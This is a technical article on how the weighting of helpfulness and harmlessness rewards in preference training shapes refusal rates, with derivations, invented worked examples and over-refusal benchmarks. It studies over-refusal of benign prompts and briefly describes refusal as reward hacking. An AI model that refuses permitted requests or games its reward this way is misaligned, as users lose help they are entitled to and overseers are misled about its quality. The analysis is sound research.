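# How the balance of helpfulness and harmlessness rewards shapes refusals in preference-trained language models

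## How preference training produces refusals

Preference training adjusts a language model using judgements about which of two responses is better. A developer first trains the model to predict the next word in a very large body of text, then trains it on example answers so that it follows instructions, and then begins preference training. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, list GPT-4, Claude and Gemini among the models trained this way. Developers often collect two kinds of judgement, one about how well a response serves the user and one about how well it avoids harm. Each kind can yield a numerical score, called a reward, and the balance between the two rewards affects which requests the model declines. Whether the rewards are separable depends on whether the word means that they can validly be added, that researchers can measure them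 independently, or that a developer can adjust one without changing the behaviour governed by the other.

Helpfulness and harmlessness can favor different responses to the same request. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the question "How to become a serial killer". One response answers it fully and clearly, and the other declines and mentions the legal risks. Someone ranking the pair for helpfulness picks the answer, and someone ranking it for harmlessness picks the refusal. Both choices are correct by their own criterion, but the model can give only one reply at a time, so training has to make one of them more likely.

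### From comparisons to scores

Preference training uses preference pairs, each made up of a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a less preferred response $y_l$. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collected separate sets of pairs for helpfulness and harmlessness at the AI company Anthropic. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked a model for help with text-based tasks and chose the more helpful and honest of two replies at each turn. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke bad behaviour (red-teaming) and chose the *more harmful* reply, so the other reply was treated as the preferred one. Dai and colleagues instead asked workers to rank the same pairs twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The workers also labelled each response safe or unsafe. A response could be labelled safe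 only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, including hate speech, privacy violation and self-harm.

A reward model turns such choices into numbers. It is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single score, $r(x,y)$. The standard assumption linking scores to choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

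Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. If two responses have equal scores, the predicted probability that people choose either one is 50%. If one response leads by one point, the predicted probability that people choose it is about 73%, and if it leads by three points, about 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the pairs.

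A Bradley-Terry model uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every response to a given prompt changes no prediction. The scores can rank responses, but they have no natural zero to mark whether a response is harmful in absolute terms. Dai and colleagues therefore trained their harm score, which they call a cost (a harmlessness reward with its sign reversed), on safety labels as well as rankings. An extra term in the loss pushes the scores of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below it.

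### From scores to behaviour

The model under training is called the policy and written $\pi_\theta$: for each prompt it gives a probability to every possible response. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts the policy to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

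The first term is the average reward of the policy's own responses. The second is the KL penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, weighted by the coefficient $\beta$. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and keeps responses varied. Developers choose very different values of $\beta$. Dai and colleagues set it at 0.1, while Bai and colleagues used 0.001 and thought the penalty might be unnecessary at that value.

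The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) raises the probability of responses that scored better than expected and lowers the probability of the rest. Refusals become common where they outscore the alternatives, even though the objective contains no rule about refusing. Because the same parameters generate the replies to every prompt, training on some prompts can also change the replies to others. For example, a model that has learned to decline questions about killing people may also decline a question about killing weeds.

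Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*, reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. For any reward, the policy that maximises the penalised objective has a known form:

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

$Z(x)$ is a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the awkward $Z(x)$ term cancels, and what remains is a loss written entirely in terms of the policy:

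$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Training then resembles ordinary classification on a fixed set of pairs, and the model does not have to generate new responses during training. The reward is implicit in the log-ratio of the probabilities that the trained model and the starting model assign to a response.

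Ordinary DPO uses one preference label per pair of responses. For the serial-killer question, someone must decide before training whether the refusal or the answer is the preferred response, $y_w$. After that, there are no separate helpfulness and harmlessness scores to reweight.

### Four places to set the balance

The most visible setting is the **reward weight**, the number that multiplies one reward before the two are added. Dai and colleagues write the fixed-weight version as $R(y,x) - \nu\, C(y,x)$, where $R$ is the helpfulness reward, $C$ the cost and $\nu$ the weight. In an invented example, the full answer to the serial-killer question has a reward of 2 and a cost of 3, and the refusal has a reward of 0 and a cost of −3. At $\nu = 0.1$ the answer scores higher, with 1.7 to the refusal's 0.3. At $\nu = 1$ the refusal scores higher, with 3 to the answer's −1. A similar weight can be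 applied earlier, to the loss that trains a single reward model on both kinds of comparison. Bai and colleagues also varied this weight, multiplying the harmlessness loss by factors from 1 to 10. Changing it affects what the reward model learns, whereas changing $\nu$ affects only how the outputs of the two trained models are combined.

A developer can also change the **share of safety data**, either in the preference pairs or in the prompts used for reinforcement learning. Bai and colleagues varied the preference pairs, training reward models on mixtures from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of 10%. They kept the total at 42,000 comparisons so that the amount of data would not affect the results. When their early models gave exaggerated replies to anything remotely sensitive, they raised the fraction of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning. Dai and colleagues reset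 their prompt mix at the start of each of three training rounds, dividing prompts into those unrelated to safety, safety prompts the model already handled, safety prompts it did not, and new attacks from red-teaming. Changing the prompt mix can shift refusals even when the reward weights stay fixed, because the mix determines how often each reward corrects the model.

A third possibility is a **limit on average harm**. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives the compact form of this problem:

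$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] \le \tau$$

The developer sets the highest tolerable average cost, $\tau$, and this limit determines the weight on harm. Dai and colleagues solve the problem with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, which acts as a harm weight that changes during training. $\lambda$ grows while the average cost is above the limit and shrinks once the policy is within it, which gives helpfulness more relative weight. They set the limit at 0 in the first round and at −3 in the next two, where negative values are on the safe side of the boundary set by the safety labels.

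They first wrote the requirement to cover every response to every prompt, then relaxed it to an average because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee the stricter version. An average limit of zero still allows a policy whose responses have a cost of +2 half the time and −2 the other half. The average is also taken over the training prompts, so adding a batch of innocuous ones can loosen the limit without a change to $\tau$. The idea carries over to direct methods. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* describes SafeDPO, from 2025, as a variant that handles the safety-constrained problem by supervised learning.

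The setting that is easiest to overlook is the **normalisation of rewards**. Many current pipelines use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to a prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. When there are two rewards, the common practice is to add them and normalise the total. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) instead normalises each reward within the group, multiplies by the weights, and then adds the results. Its simplest example has two responses and two rewards that are each 0 or 1. Normalising the total gives −0.71 and 0.71 whether the responses total 0 and 1 or 0 and 2, although the better response satisfies both criteria only in the second case. Normalising each reward separately doubles the values in the second case, to −1.41 and 1.41.

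Liu and colleagues study tool use, mathematics and code, not refusals, but the arithmetic applies to any pair of rewards. If harmlessness scores within a group spread ten times as widely as helpfulness scores, adding the two before normalising makes the ordering depend mostly on harmlessness, even at equal weights. Normalising each reward before adding gives them an equal spread. A reward's effective weight, meaning its influence on the update after accounting for scale and normalisation, can therefore differ from its weight in the configuration file.

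### Counting refusals

A refusal rate is the share of prompts in a stated set that a model declines to answer. Whether a rate is desirable depends on the prompts, since 90% would be good for requests for help with violence but far too high for requests for recipes. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) defines over-refusal, the failure on benign prompts, as refusing to give a helpful response even when a safe and plausible answer is possible. One of its examples is a shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for.

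Two test sets recur in this literature. One is *XSTest*, which Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote by hand. It has 250 safe prompts, 25 in each of ten types, that superficially resemble unsafe ones. The types include words with a second meaning ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), figures of speech, violence inside a video game, definitions, historical events and private details of fictional characters. Another 200 prompts are unsafe counterparts made with minimal edits, so that "kill a Python process" becomes "kill a person". These are meant to catch a model that scores perfectly on the safe prompts by complying with everything.

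OR-Bench was built with less care but on a larger scale. Cui and colleagues had a lightly restricted model, Mixtral 8x7B, write 2,000 toxic requests in each of ten categories and rewrite each one into five prompts that look alarming but are benign. Three other language models then voted on whether each rewrite was safe. Prompts that failed the vote were still kept if a model without safety moderation answered them and the voters judged the answer safe. The benchmark contains 80,000 of these prompts, plus 600 toxic ones to detect models that comply with everything. A harder subset contains about 1,000 safe prompts that at least three of the largest or newest models had rejected. Refusal rates on this subset don't show how often users meet refusals, because the researchers selected its prompts for being refused. A few of the "safe" prompts in OR-Bench are also probably unsafe. Cui and colleagues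 estimate that if 10% of the rewrites were toxic before the vote, about 1.8% of those that passed would be.

Studies differ in what they count as a refusal. Röttger and colleagues read every response and sorted it into one of three classes. Full compliance is any direct attempt to answer, however inaccurate. Full refusal includes replies that offer only an alternative, such as decorating a piñata instead of smashing it. Partial refusal mixes the two, as when a model objects that killing time at the airport is unsafe and then lists ways to pass the time. Automatic methods use other criteria. Cui and colleagues matched keywords on the full 80,000 prompts and used GPT-4 as a judge on the hard and toxic sets. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) compares the opening of each response with stock refusal phrases and counts a match as a refusal regardless of what follows. A human reader would therefore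 label the airport reply a partial refusal, while a detector that checks only openings would very likely label it a refusal. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), which sorts responses into refusal, safe compliance and unsafe compliance, acknowledges that the label for such borderline replies depends on the judge. Most of its measures combine refusals and safe answers into one class of "safe output", so they cannot show whether a model became safer by refusing more or by answering better.

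Bai and colleagues contrast two replies to harmful prompts. One is a bare "I can't answer that", and the other, which they call the "hostage negotiator" style, explains why the request is harmful and perhaps tries to dissuade the person. Both withhold the harmful content, but only the second gives the user anything. Their harmlessness data could not teach the second style well because workers had picked the worst responses, never the best. If the reward model scores both styles about equally, the bare refusal is easier to learn. This is one way refusal can become reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without the improvement it was meant to measure.

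*RefusalBench* (2026), a study of biological research prompts, argues that a refusal rate reported alone is misleading, even when carefully counted, and that evaluators should also report how well refusals separate harmful prompts from benign ones. One such measure is Youden's $J$, here the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the rate on benign prompts, which is zero for a model that refuses either everything or nothing.

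Many experiments on reward balance report neither rate. They report win rates, the share of head-to-head comparisons in which a judge prefers one model's response to another's, or Elo scores, which express the same information on a different scale. A lead of 100 Elo points corresponds to winning about 64% of comparisons. A judge who sees two refusals may still prefer one for its tone. A win rate also depends on the opponent and on the judge's instructions. When Dai and colleagues asked GPT-4 to compare responses for harmlessness, they also asked for responses that follow the user's instructions, and said that a response already safe should "try to bring more helpful information". A model can then improve its harmlessness win rate by refusing less, as long as its answers are safe. A helpfulness win rate can rise while the number of refusals stays the same, because the answers the model does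 give have become clearer or more complete.

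## What theory predicts when the reward weight changes

Training maximises the average of $H + wS$ minus the KL penalty, where $H$ is the helpfulness reward, $S$ is the harmlessness reward and $w$ is the weight on harmlessness. A short calculation gives the refusal rate at each $w$ if the policy can give any probability to any response and training reaches the optimum. Real training meets neither condition fully, but the result is a useful baseline for interpreting measured weight sweeps. It also implies a limit on how far a developer can adjust one reward without disturbing the behaviour that the other governs.

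### From the weight to the odds of refusing

For a single prompt, training maximises

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\left[H(y)+wS(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

The formula behind DPO gives the best policy, with $H+wS$ as the reward and $Z_w$ as the constant:

$$\pi_w(y)=\frac{1}{Z_w}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{(H(y)+wS(y))/\beta}$$

Rewriting the objective in terms of $\pi_w$ shows why no other policy does better:

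$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z_w-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_w)$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so $\pi_w$ is the only policy that maximises $J$. Dymetman (2026) derives this result and several related ones from the same property of KL divergence in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*. He also notes that the formula was familiar in statistical physics and control theory before language model researchers largely rediscovered it.

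Suppose that a prompt has only two possible replies, one refusal and one compliant answer. Let $p$ be the trained policy's probability of refusing and $p_0$ the starting model's. Dividing the probability of refusal by the probability of compliance removes $Z_w$, and taking logarithms gives

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}+\frac{\Delta H+w\,\Delta S}{\beta}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the refusal's score minus the compliant answer's score. $\Delta H$ is usually negative, because refusing is less helpful, and $\Delta S$ is usually positive. The left-hand side is the log-odds of refusing, which is 0 when the policy refuses half the time, about 2.2 at 90% and about −2.2 at 10%.

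The log-odds rise in a straight line as $w$ increases, with slope $\Delta S/\beta$. The refusal rate itself does not, because a fixed step in log-odds matters much more near 50% than near 0% or 100%. Differentiating gives the sensitivity of refusal to the weight:

$$\frac{dp}{dw}=p(1-p)\,\frac{\Delta S}{\beta}$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when $p$ is 50% and about 0.01 when $p$ is 1%, so a small change in weight changes the probability of refusal about 25 times as much at 50% as at 1%. That probability therefore barely changes when one reply is much more likely than the other. Raising it from 10% to 90% takes an increase in $w$ of about $4.4\beta/\Delta S$.

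The same unevenness appears when there are many possible responses. In *SURF*, Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026) derive how fast the ideal policy moves along the trade-off between two objectives as the weight changes. Apart from a factor that depends only on the weight, this speed is the variance of the difference between the two rewards across the policy's own responses, divided by $\beta$. With two responses, the variance again contains the factor $p(1-p)$. They tested the idea by training a small Qwen model to summarise Reddit posts, with one reward for quality and another for factual faithfulness. At evenly spaced weights, the largest gap between the results of neighbouring models was about six times the smallest. Choosing weights to even out the gaps cut this ratio to about three, although that estimate varied widely between batches. The experiment did not involve refusals, but it suggests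 that evenly spaced weights can leave parts of a trade-off almost unsampled.

The refusal rate also depends on the starting policy. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a response with zero starting probability stays at zero whatever its reward, because the penalty for producing it would be infinite. Language models rarely give a response a probability of exactly zero, but a model that almost never refuses at the start needs a larger weight on harmlessness to reach a given refusal rate.

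### Two prompts under one weight

An invented example shows how this works with two prompts. Let $\beta = 0.5$ and let the starting model refuse both prompts 10% of the time. For a harmful prompt, refusing loses 2 points of helpfulness and gains 4 points of harmlessness ($\Delta H=-2$, $\Delta S=4$). For an alarming but benign prompt, refusing loses 3 points of helpfulness and gains only 1 point of harmlessness ($\Delta H=-3$, $\Delta S=1$), perhaps because the reward model reacts to a threatening word. The formula gives these refusal rates, with a second pair of columns for half the KL coefficient:

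| Weight $w$ | Harmful, $\beta=0.5$ | Benign, $\beta=0.5$ | Harmful, $\beta=0.25$ | Benign, $\beta=0.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 0.07% | 10% | under 0.01% |
| 1 | 86% | 0.2% | 99.7% | under 0.01% |
| 2 | over 99.9% | 1.5% | over 99.9% | 0.2% |
| 4 | over 99.9% | 45% | over 99.9% | 86% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 86% | over 99.9% | 99.7% |

At $\beta=0.5$, refusal reaches 50% near $w=0.77$ for the harmful prompt and near $w=4.10$ for the benign one. For $w$ between roughly 1.05 and 3, the policy refuses the harmful prompt at least 90% of the time and the benign one at most 10% of the time. Doubling the weight from 1 to 2 would raise refusal of the benign prompt by little more than one percentage point, but doubling it again would raise that refusal to 45%, with almost no further gain on the harmful prompt. A developer who tried only the first doubling might conclude that greater safety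 adds almost no over-refusal.

The example shows how separability can fail. Both prompts have the same weight, and the harmlessness reward affects the benign prompt because its $\Delta S$ is not zero. Changing $w$ leaves a refusal rate unchanged only if the two replies have equal harmlessness scores, or if one reply is already so strongly preferred that the change makes no practical difference. Even with a perfectly trained policy, harmlessness can therefore be adjustable with little effect on helpfulness over one range of weights and conflict sharply with it over another.

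Halving $\beta$ doubles the influence of both rewards, so its effect differs from that of doubling the weight. At $w=2$ it lowers refusal of the benign prompt from 1.5% to 0.2%, because compliance has the higher total reward there, and at $w=4$ it raises refusal from 45% to 86%. The 50% points move to about 0.64 and 3.55. As $\beta$ shrinks further, they approach 0.5 and 3, the weights at which refusal and compliance have equal total reward. The curves also become steeper, and in the limit the model switches from never refusing to always refusing at a single weight for each prompt.

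This concentration on one reply is part of the objective, so better optimisation does not remove it. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that, in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the reward, the starting model and the type and strength of the penalty together determine the target distribution, and that weak penalties tend to concentrate it. At the coefficient of 0.001 that Bai and colleagues used, a lead of 0.01 points in total reward for refusing would be enough to raise the refusal rate from 10% to above 99.9% at the optimum. A training run that stops early would not get that far, so at such small coefficients the length of training probably has a large effect on the refusal rate.

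A poor choice of weight also matters more when the penalty is weak. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows that with a small enough KL coefficient, a policy trained on one weighting of helpfulness, harmlessness and other criteria concentrates on the responses that are best under that weighting. If a different weighting favours different responses, the policy does strictly worse under it than a system that chooses among responses only after it has the new weights. In the table, a model trained at $w=5$ and $\beta=0.25$ answers the benign prompt about once in 300 attempts, so repeated sampling is an inefficient way to recover a helpful answer.

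### Refusal rates over many prompts and replies

A measured refusal rate is an average over prompts, and each prompt has its own score gaps and starting rate. The average can level off even though every prompt follows the same formula. In a test set split equally between the two invented prompts, the overall refusal rate at $\beta=0.5$ is 43% at $w=1$, 51% at $w=2$ and 72% at $w=4$. The rate rises slowly around $w=2$ because the harmful prompt has already switched to refusal and the benign one has not yet started to switch. A benchmark of prompts with similar score gaps would show a much sharper jump.

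Most prompts also have more than two possible replies, which changes the prediction considerably. Suppose the benign prompt has a third reply, a careful answer that is half a point less helpful than the plain one but has the same harmlessness score as the refusal. The starting probabilities are 80% for the plain answer and 10% each for the careful answer and the refusal. Raising $w$ moves probability from the plain answer to the careful one, whose combined reward stays 2.5 points above the refusal's at every weight. At $\beta=0.5$, the probability of refusal never reaches 1%, whereas with two replies it was 86% at $w=5$.

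In general, the log-odds of refusing change with $w$ at a rate of $(\bar S_{\mathrm{refuse}}-\bar S_{\mathrm{comply}})/\beta$, where each bar is an average over the current policy's replies of that kind. This follows from a standard result that Dymetman includes: the slope of $\log Z_w$ is the average of the quantity that the weight multiplies. As $w$ increases, the policy's compliant replies tend to become safer, so their average moves closer to that of the refusals and the log-odds of refusing rise more slowly. How much over-refusal a large weight produces therefore depends partly on whether the starting model can write safe, helpful answers and whether the harmlessness reward model scores them as safe. If the reward model scored the careful answer 0.2 points below the refusal, the refusal would become the more likely reply at $w=12.5$.

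### Comparing weights between papers

A weight of 2 can have very different effects in two papers, because the weight enters the formula only through the product $w\,\Delta S$. If one reward model's harmlessness scores are ten times as spread out as another's, a weight of 0.1 on the first has the same effect as a weight of 1 on the second. A constant added to every score for a prompt still cancels in $\Delta S$, but rescaling the scores changes the weight's effect, and group normalisation changes the scale again during training.

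Score gaps can also exaggerate differences that people would hardly notice. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, consider two replies that people would prefer to a reference reply 99% and 99.9% of the time. A reader might find both equally good, and the reward model probably cannot tell them apart reliably, but their Bradley-Terry scores differ by about 2.3 points. With a KL coefficient of 1, that gap multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring reply over the other by about ten. With a coefficient of 0.5, it multiplies them by about 100.

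Papers also write the weights in different ways. Many use weights that add up to one, such as $aH+(1-a)S$ with penalty $\beta$. Taking the factor $a$ outside gives

$$aH+(1-a)S-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}=a\left[H+\frac{1-a}{a}S-\frac{\beta}{a}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\right]$$

where $H$, $S$ and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ now stand for averages over the policy's responses. Multiplying a whole objective by a positive number does not change which policy is best, and *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) states the corresponding rule for rescaling a reward and its KL coefficient together. The version with weights adding to one is therefore equivalent to $H+wS$ with $w=(1-a)/a$ and penalty $\beta/a$.

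Converting $a$ to $w$ also requires dividing the penalty $\beta$ by $a$, which is easy to forget. Setting $a=0.2$ gives $w=4$. Reproducing the table's 45% refusal of the benign prompt then requires $\beta=0.1$, because $0.1/0.2=0.5$. If $\beta$ stays at 0.5, the equivalent penalty is 2.5 and refusal is only 14%.

The two conventions also produce differently shaped refusal curves. Lowering $a$ from 0.9 to 0.1 at a fixed $\beta$ raises the equivalent $w$ from 0.11 to 9 and the equivalent penalty from 1.1 to 10 times $\beta$. Suppose two teams used identical reward models, the same starting model and $\beta=0.5$. The team using $aH+(1-a)S$ would see refusal of the benign prompt reach only 45% with all the weight on harmlessness, because the reward gap cannot exceed $\Delta S=1$. The team using $H+wS$ would see refusal approach 100% as $w$ increased. To compare their results, a reader would need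 the score gaps on the same prompts, the KL coefficient and the starting refusal rate as well as the weights.

### Whether weighted sums miss some trade-offs

In general, optimising a weighted sum of objectives can leave some compromises out of reach, whatever the weights. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy improves one objective without making another worse, and the Pareto front is the set of results that such policies achieve. A weighted sum can miss whole regions of the front when the front is not convex, meaning roughly that it bends inwards. *Harmony Harness* (2026), a paper on improving the software around AI agents, states this common objection to fixed weights. Whether it applies to preference training depends on what the policy can do.

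Suppose a prompt has three replies, with helpfulness and harmlessness scores of (3, 0) for a full answer, (0, 3) for a refusal and (1, 1) for a vague answer. If the model must always give the same reply, the vague answer is Pareto optimal, because neither alternative beats it on both scores. But the vague answer never has the highest total reward, because the harmlessness weight $w$ would have to be at least 2 for it to match the full answer and at most 0.5 for it to match the refusal.

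The result changes if the policy can choose at random. Giving the full answer half the time and refusing the other half yields average rewards of (1.5, 1.5), which are better than the vague answer's on both objectives. If a policy follows one strategy with probability $t$ and another with probability $1-t$, its average rewards are the same mixture of the two strategies' averages. Every point on the straight line between two achievable results is therefore achievable, so the set of achievable averages is convex and its front cannot bend inwards. Each point on the front then has a straight line through it with the whole set on one side, and the slope of this line gives the weights for which that point maximizes the weighted sum of rewards.

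The argument still holds with a KL penalty because KL divergence is convex in the policy, so a mixture of two policies has a divergence no greater than the average of their divergences. If closeness to the starting model counts as a third objective, every Pareto-optimal combination of average helpfulness, average harmlessness and closeness maximises some weighted sum of the three. Reaching all of these combinations may require changing $\beta$ as well as $w$, and at the extremes one of the weights can be zero.

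Work on scalarisation, which turns several objectives into one, supports this conclusion. In *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove that when policies can be random, the achievable averages form a convex polytope (a flat-sided solid), and the policies that maximise some weighted sum with positive weights are exactly the Pareto-optimal ones. They also prove that this guarantee fails for deterministic policies. Their result doesn't include a KL penalty, but Jiang and colleagues show that weights can reach the whole Pareto front when both objectives include one. Therefore, any compromise the ideal policy can reach under a limit on average harm, like the one Dai and colleagues used, can also be reached with some fixed weight.

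Even when every point on the front can be reached, some can be hard to select. Qiu and colleagues observe that if part of the front is a straight line, all the policies along it share one weight, so the weight alone cannot choose between them. The harmful prompt in the earlier example has this problem when there is no KL penalty. At $w=0.5$, every refusal rate from 0% to 100% has the same total reward, and at any other weight the best rate is either 0% or 100%. Qiu and colleagues recommend Tchebycheff scalarisation, which minimises the largest weighted shortfall from the best achievable value of each objective and can pick out separate points on a straight front. A KL penalty also solves the problem in the two-reply case, because each refusal rate strictly between 0% and 100% then has its own weight.

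The convexity argument assumes that the policy can take any form, but a real network has a limited number of parameters. Averaging the parameters of two models does not generally produce a model that mixes their replies, and a network of fixed size may be unable to represent the mixture. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) analyses simple linear networks that share one layer between several prediction tasks. When the shared layer is wide enough, the tasks do not compete, and any task weights reach the single best result. When it is too narrow, the achievable errors form several joined surfaces, and weighted sums can trace the whole front only under particular conditions. How closely large language models resemble the narrow case when they learn to refuse is an open question. Their size alone does not settle it, because harmful and benign prompts can still compete for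 the same internal features.

Training may also fail to find the optimum for a given weight. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* that weighted losses work poorly when the helpfulness and harmlessness data push the parameters in opposing directions, because the combined step can miss a direction that would improve both. Their method adjusts each step to reduce the conflict. However, their convergence theorem shows that the method ends at a critical point of the same weighted loss, where the loss is flat to small changes in the parameters. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that the weighted objective excludes good compromises. The practical gains they report could come from the adjusted steps leading to a better critical point of a non-convex loss.

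A more basic difficulty arises when the developer's goal does not depend on average rewards. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that even a non-linear goal leads to a Pareto-optimal policy if it depends only on the averages and always improves when one of them improves. Without a KL penalty, that policy is also among the maximisers of some weighted sum, although the developer cannot work out the weight from the goal in advance.

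The best policy can change when the goal depends on the spread of responses. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (Takakura, Wachi and colleagues, 2026) studies models whose users draw several responses and keep the one with the highest reward. In its example, a response is a number $y$ between 0 and 1. One reward, $1-y^2$, is highest at 0, and the other, $1-(1-y)^2$, is highest at 1. With equal weights and no penalty, maximizing the weighted sum always produces 0.5, which earns 0.75 on each reward. If users instead draw two responses and keep the better one for whichever reward matters to them, the best policy spreads its responses evenly between 0 and 1, and the average result on either reward rises to about 0.83.

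Repeated sampling can undermine refusals. A policy that refuses a harmful prompt 90% of the time may have an acceptable average harm score, but someone who asks ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one answer if each reply is drawn independently. Keeping that chance below 1% requires a refusal rate of about 99.9% on each attempt. Because the average used in training counts each attempt separately, a policy that answers or refuses at random can score better than one that always replies cautiously, while giving a persistent user everything they asked for.

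## When two rewards can be combined

A policy that maximises $H+wS$ can still give poor replies if a higher total doesn't reliably mean a better reply. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues worked out when a sum of rewards has a definite meaning. Their argument concerns only one of the three senses of separability.

### Three senses of separability

Adding two rewards is valid when a higher total always means a better response for a stated goal. The two qualities are measured independently when a rater's score for one does not depend on what the rater thinks of the other. The rewards can be controlled independently when a developer can adjust one without changing the behaviour that the other governs. Any of these conditions can hold while another fails.

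*JudgeProfile* (2026), a study of subjectivity in human and machine judges, includes a case where two qualities can be measured separately but not validly added into one score. Seven people compared two replies. All seven found reply A more hedged and reply B more direct, yet two preferred A overall and five preferred B. Their agreement about caution and directness did not determine how to weigh one against the other.

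Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, make the same point with exact scores. In their example, two answers to a travel question pass or fail four criteria. One answer wins by 0.70 to 0.30 under one set of weights and loses by the same margin under another, and the grading rubric permits both sets. They also gave six open-weight language models the exact criterion results for 1,345 pairs with conflicting criteria and told them to name no winner. The models named one in 9% to 81% of the pairs. In all 577 cases where the choice stayed the same after the order of the responses was swapped, the model chose the response that won more criteria, although the instructions had forbidden that rule. Reasoning modes nearly eliminated such violations in the models tested with them, but better reasoning cannot determine a weight that the rubric doesn't specify.

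Adding two scores can also be valid even when they are not measured independently. Suppose a company decides that one point of harmlessness is worth two points of helpfulness, so that $H+2S$ is correct by definition. A rater who dislikes a reply's preachy tone takes a point off both scores. The total falls by three points for a fault that should have lowered it by one. Psychologists call this the halo effect, which *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) defines, following earlier work, as "the influence of a global evaluation on evaluations of individual attributes".

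Correlated scores alone do not show a halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay marking, attributes most of the correlation between raw trait scores to the writers, since people who are good at one aspect of writing tend to be good at others. The correlation left after adjustment depended heavily on the method. For the same human raters, it ranged from 0.00 to 0.26 under one calibration and from 0.36 to 0.59 under another.

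Scoring helpfulness and harmlessness separately does not guarantee that a developer can control them separately. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained small reward models on helpfulness comparisons alone or harmlessness comparisons alone. The harmlessness models ranked the right response higher 98.7% of the time on XSTest prompts that a model should refuse, but only 5.8% of the time on prompts that it should answer, because they nearly always preferred the refusal. Although no helpfulness labels influenced these scores, a developer who gave them more weight would also increase refusals of benign prompts.

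A developer can use a simple filter to block prompts on a fixed list of topics before they reach the model. Adding a topic to the list doesn't change replies on any other topic, and it doesn't require the developer to decide how much helpfulness to give up for a given reduction in harm.

### From a score to the probability of a good response

Wang and colleagues begin with a goal and derive the reward that serves it. They want the model's outputs to resemble the starting model's outputs after someone has thrown away the bad ones. Let $G=1$ if a response is good. By Bayes' rule, the distribution of good responses is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,P(G=1 \mid x,y)$. An exponent allows the developer to choose how strongly to favour them:

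$$\pi_{\mathrm{target}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,P(G=1 \mid x,y)^{1/\beta}$$

This matches the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty when the reward is $u(x,y)=\log P(G=1 \mid x,y)$, the logarithm of the probability that the response is good.

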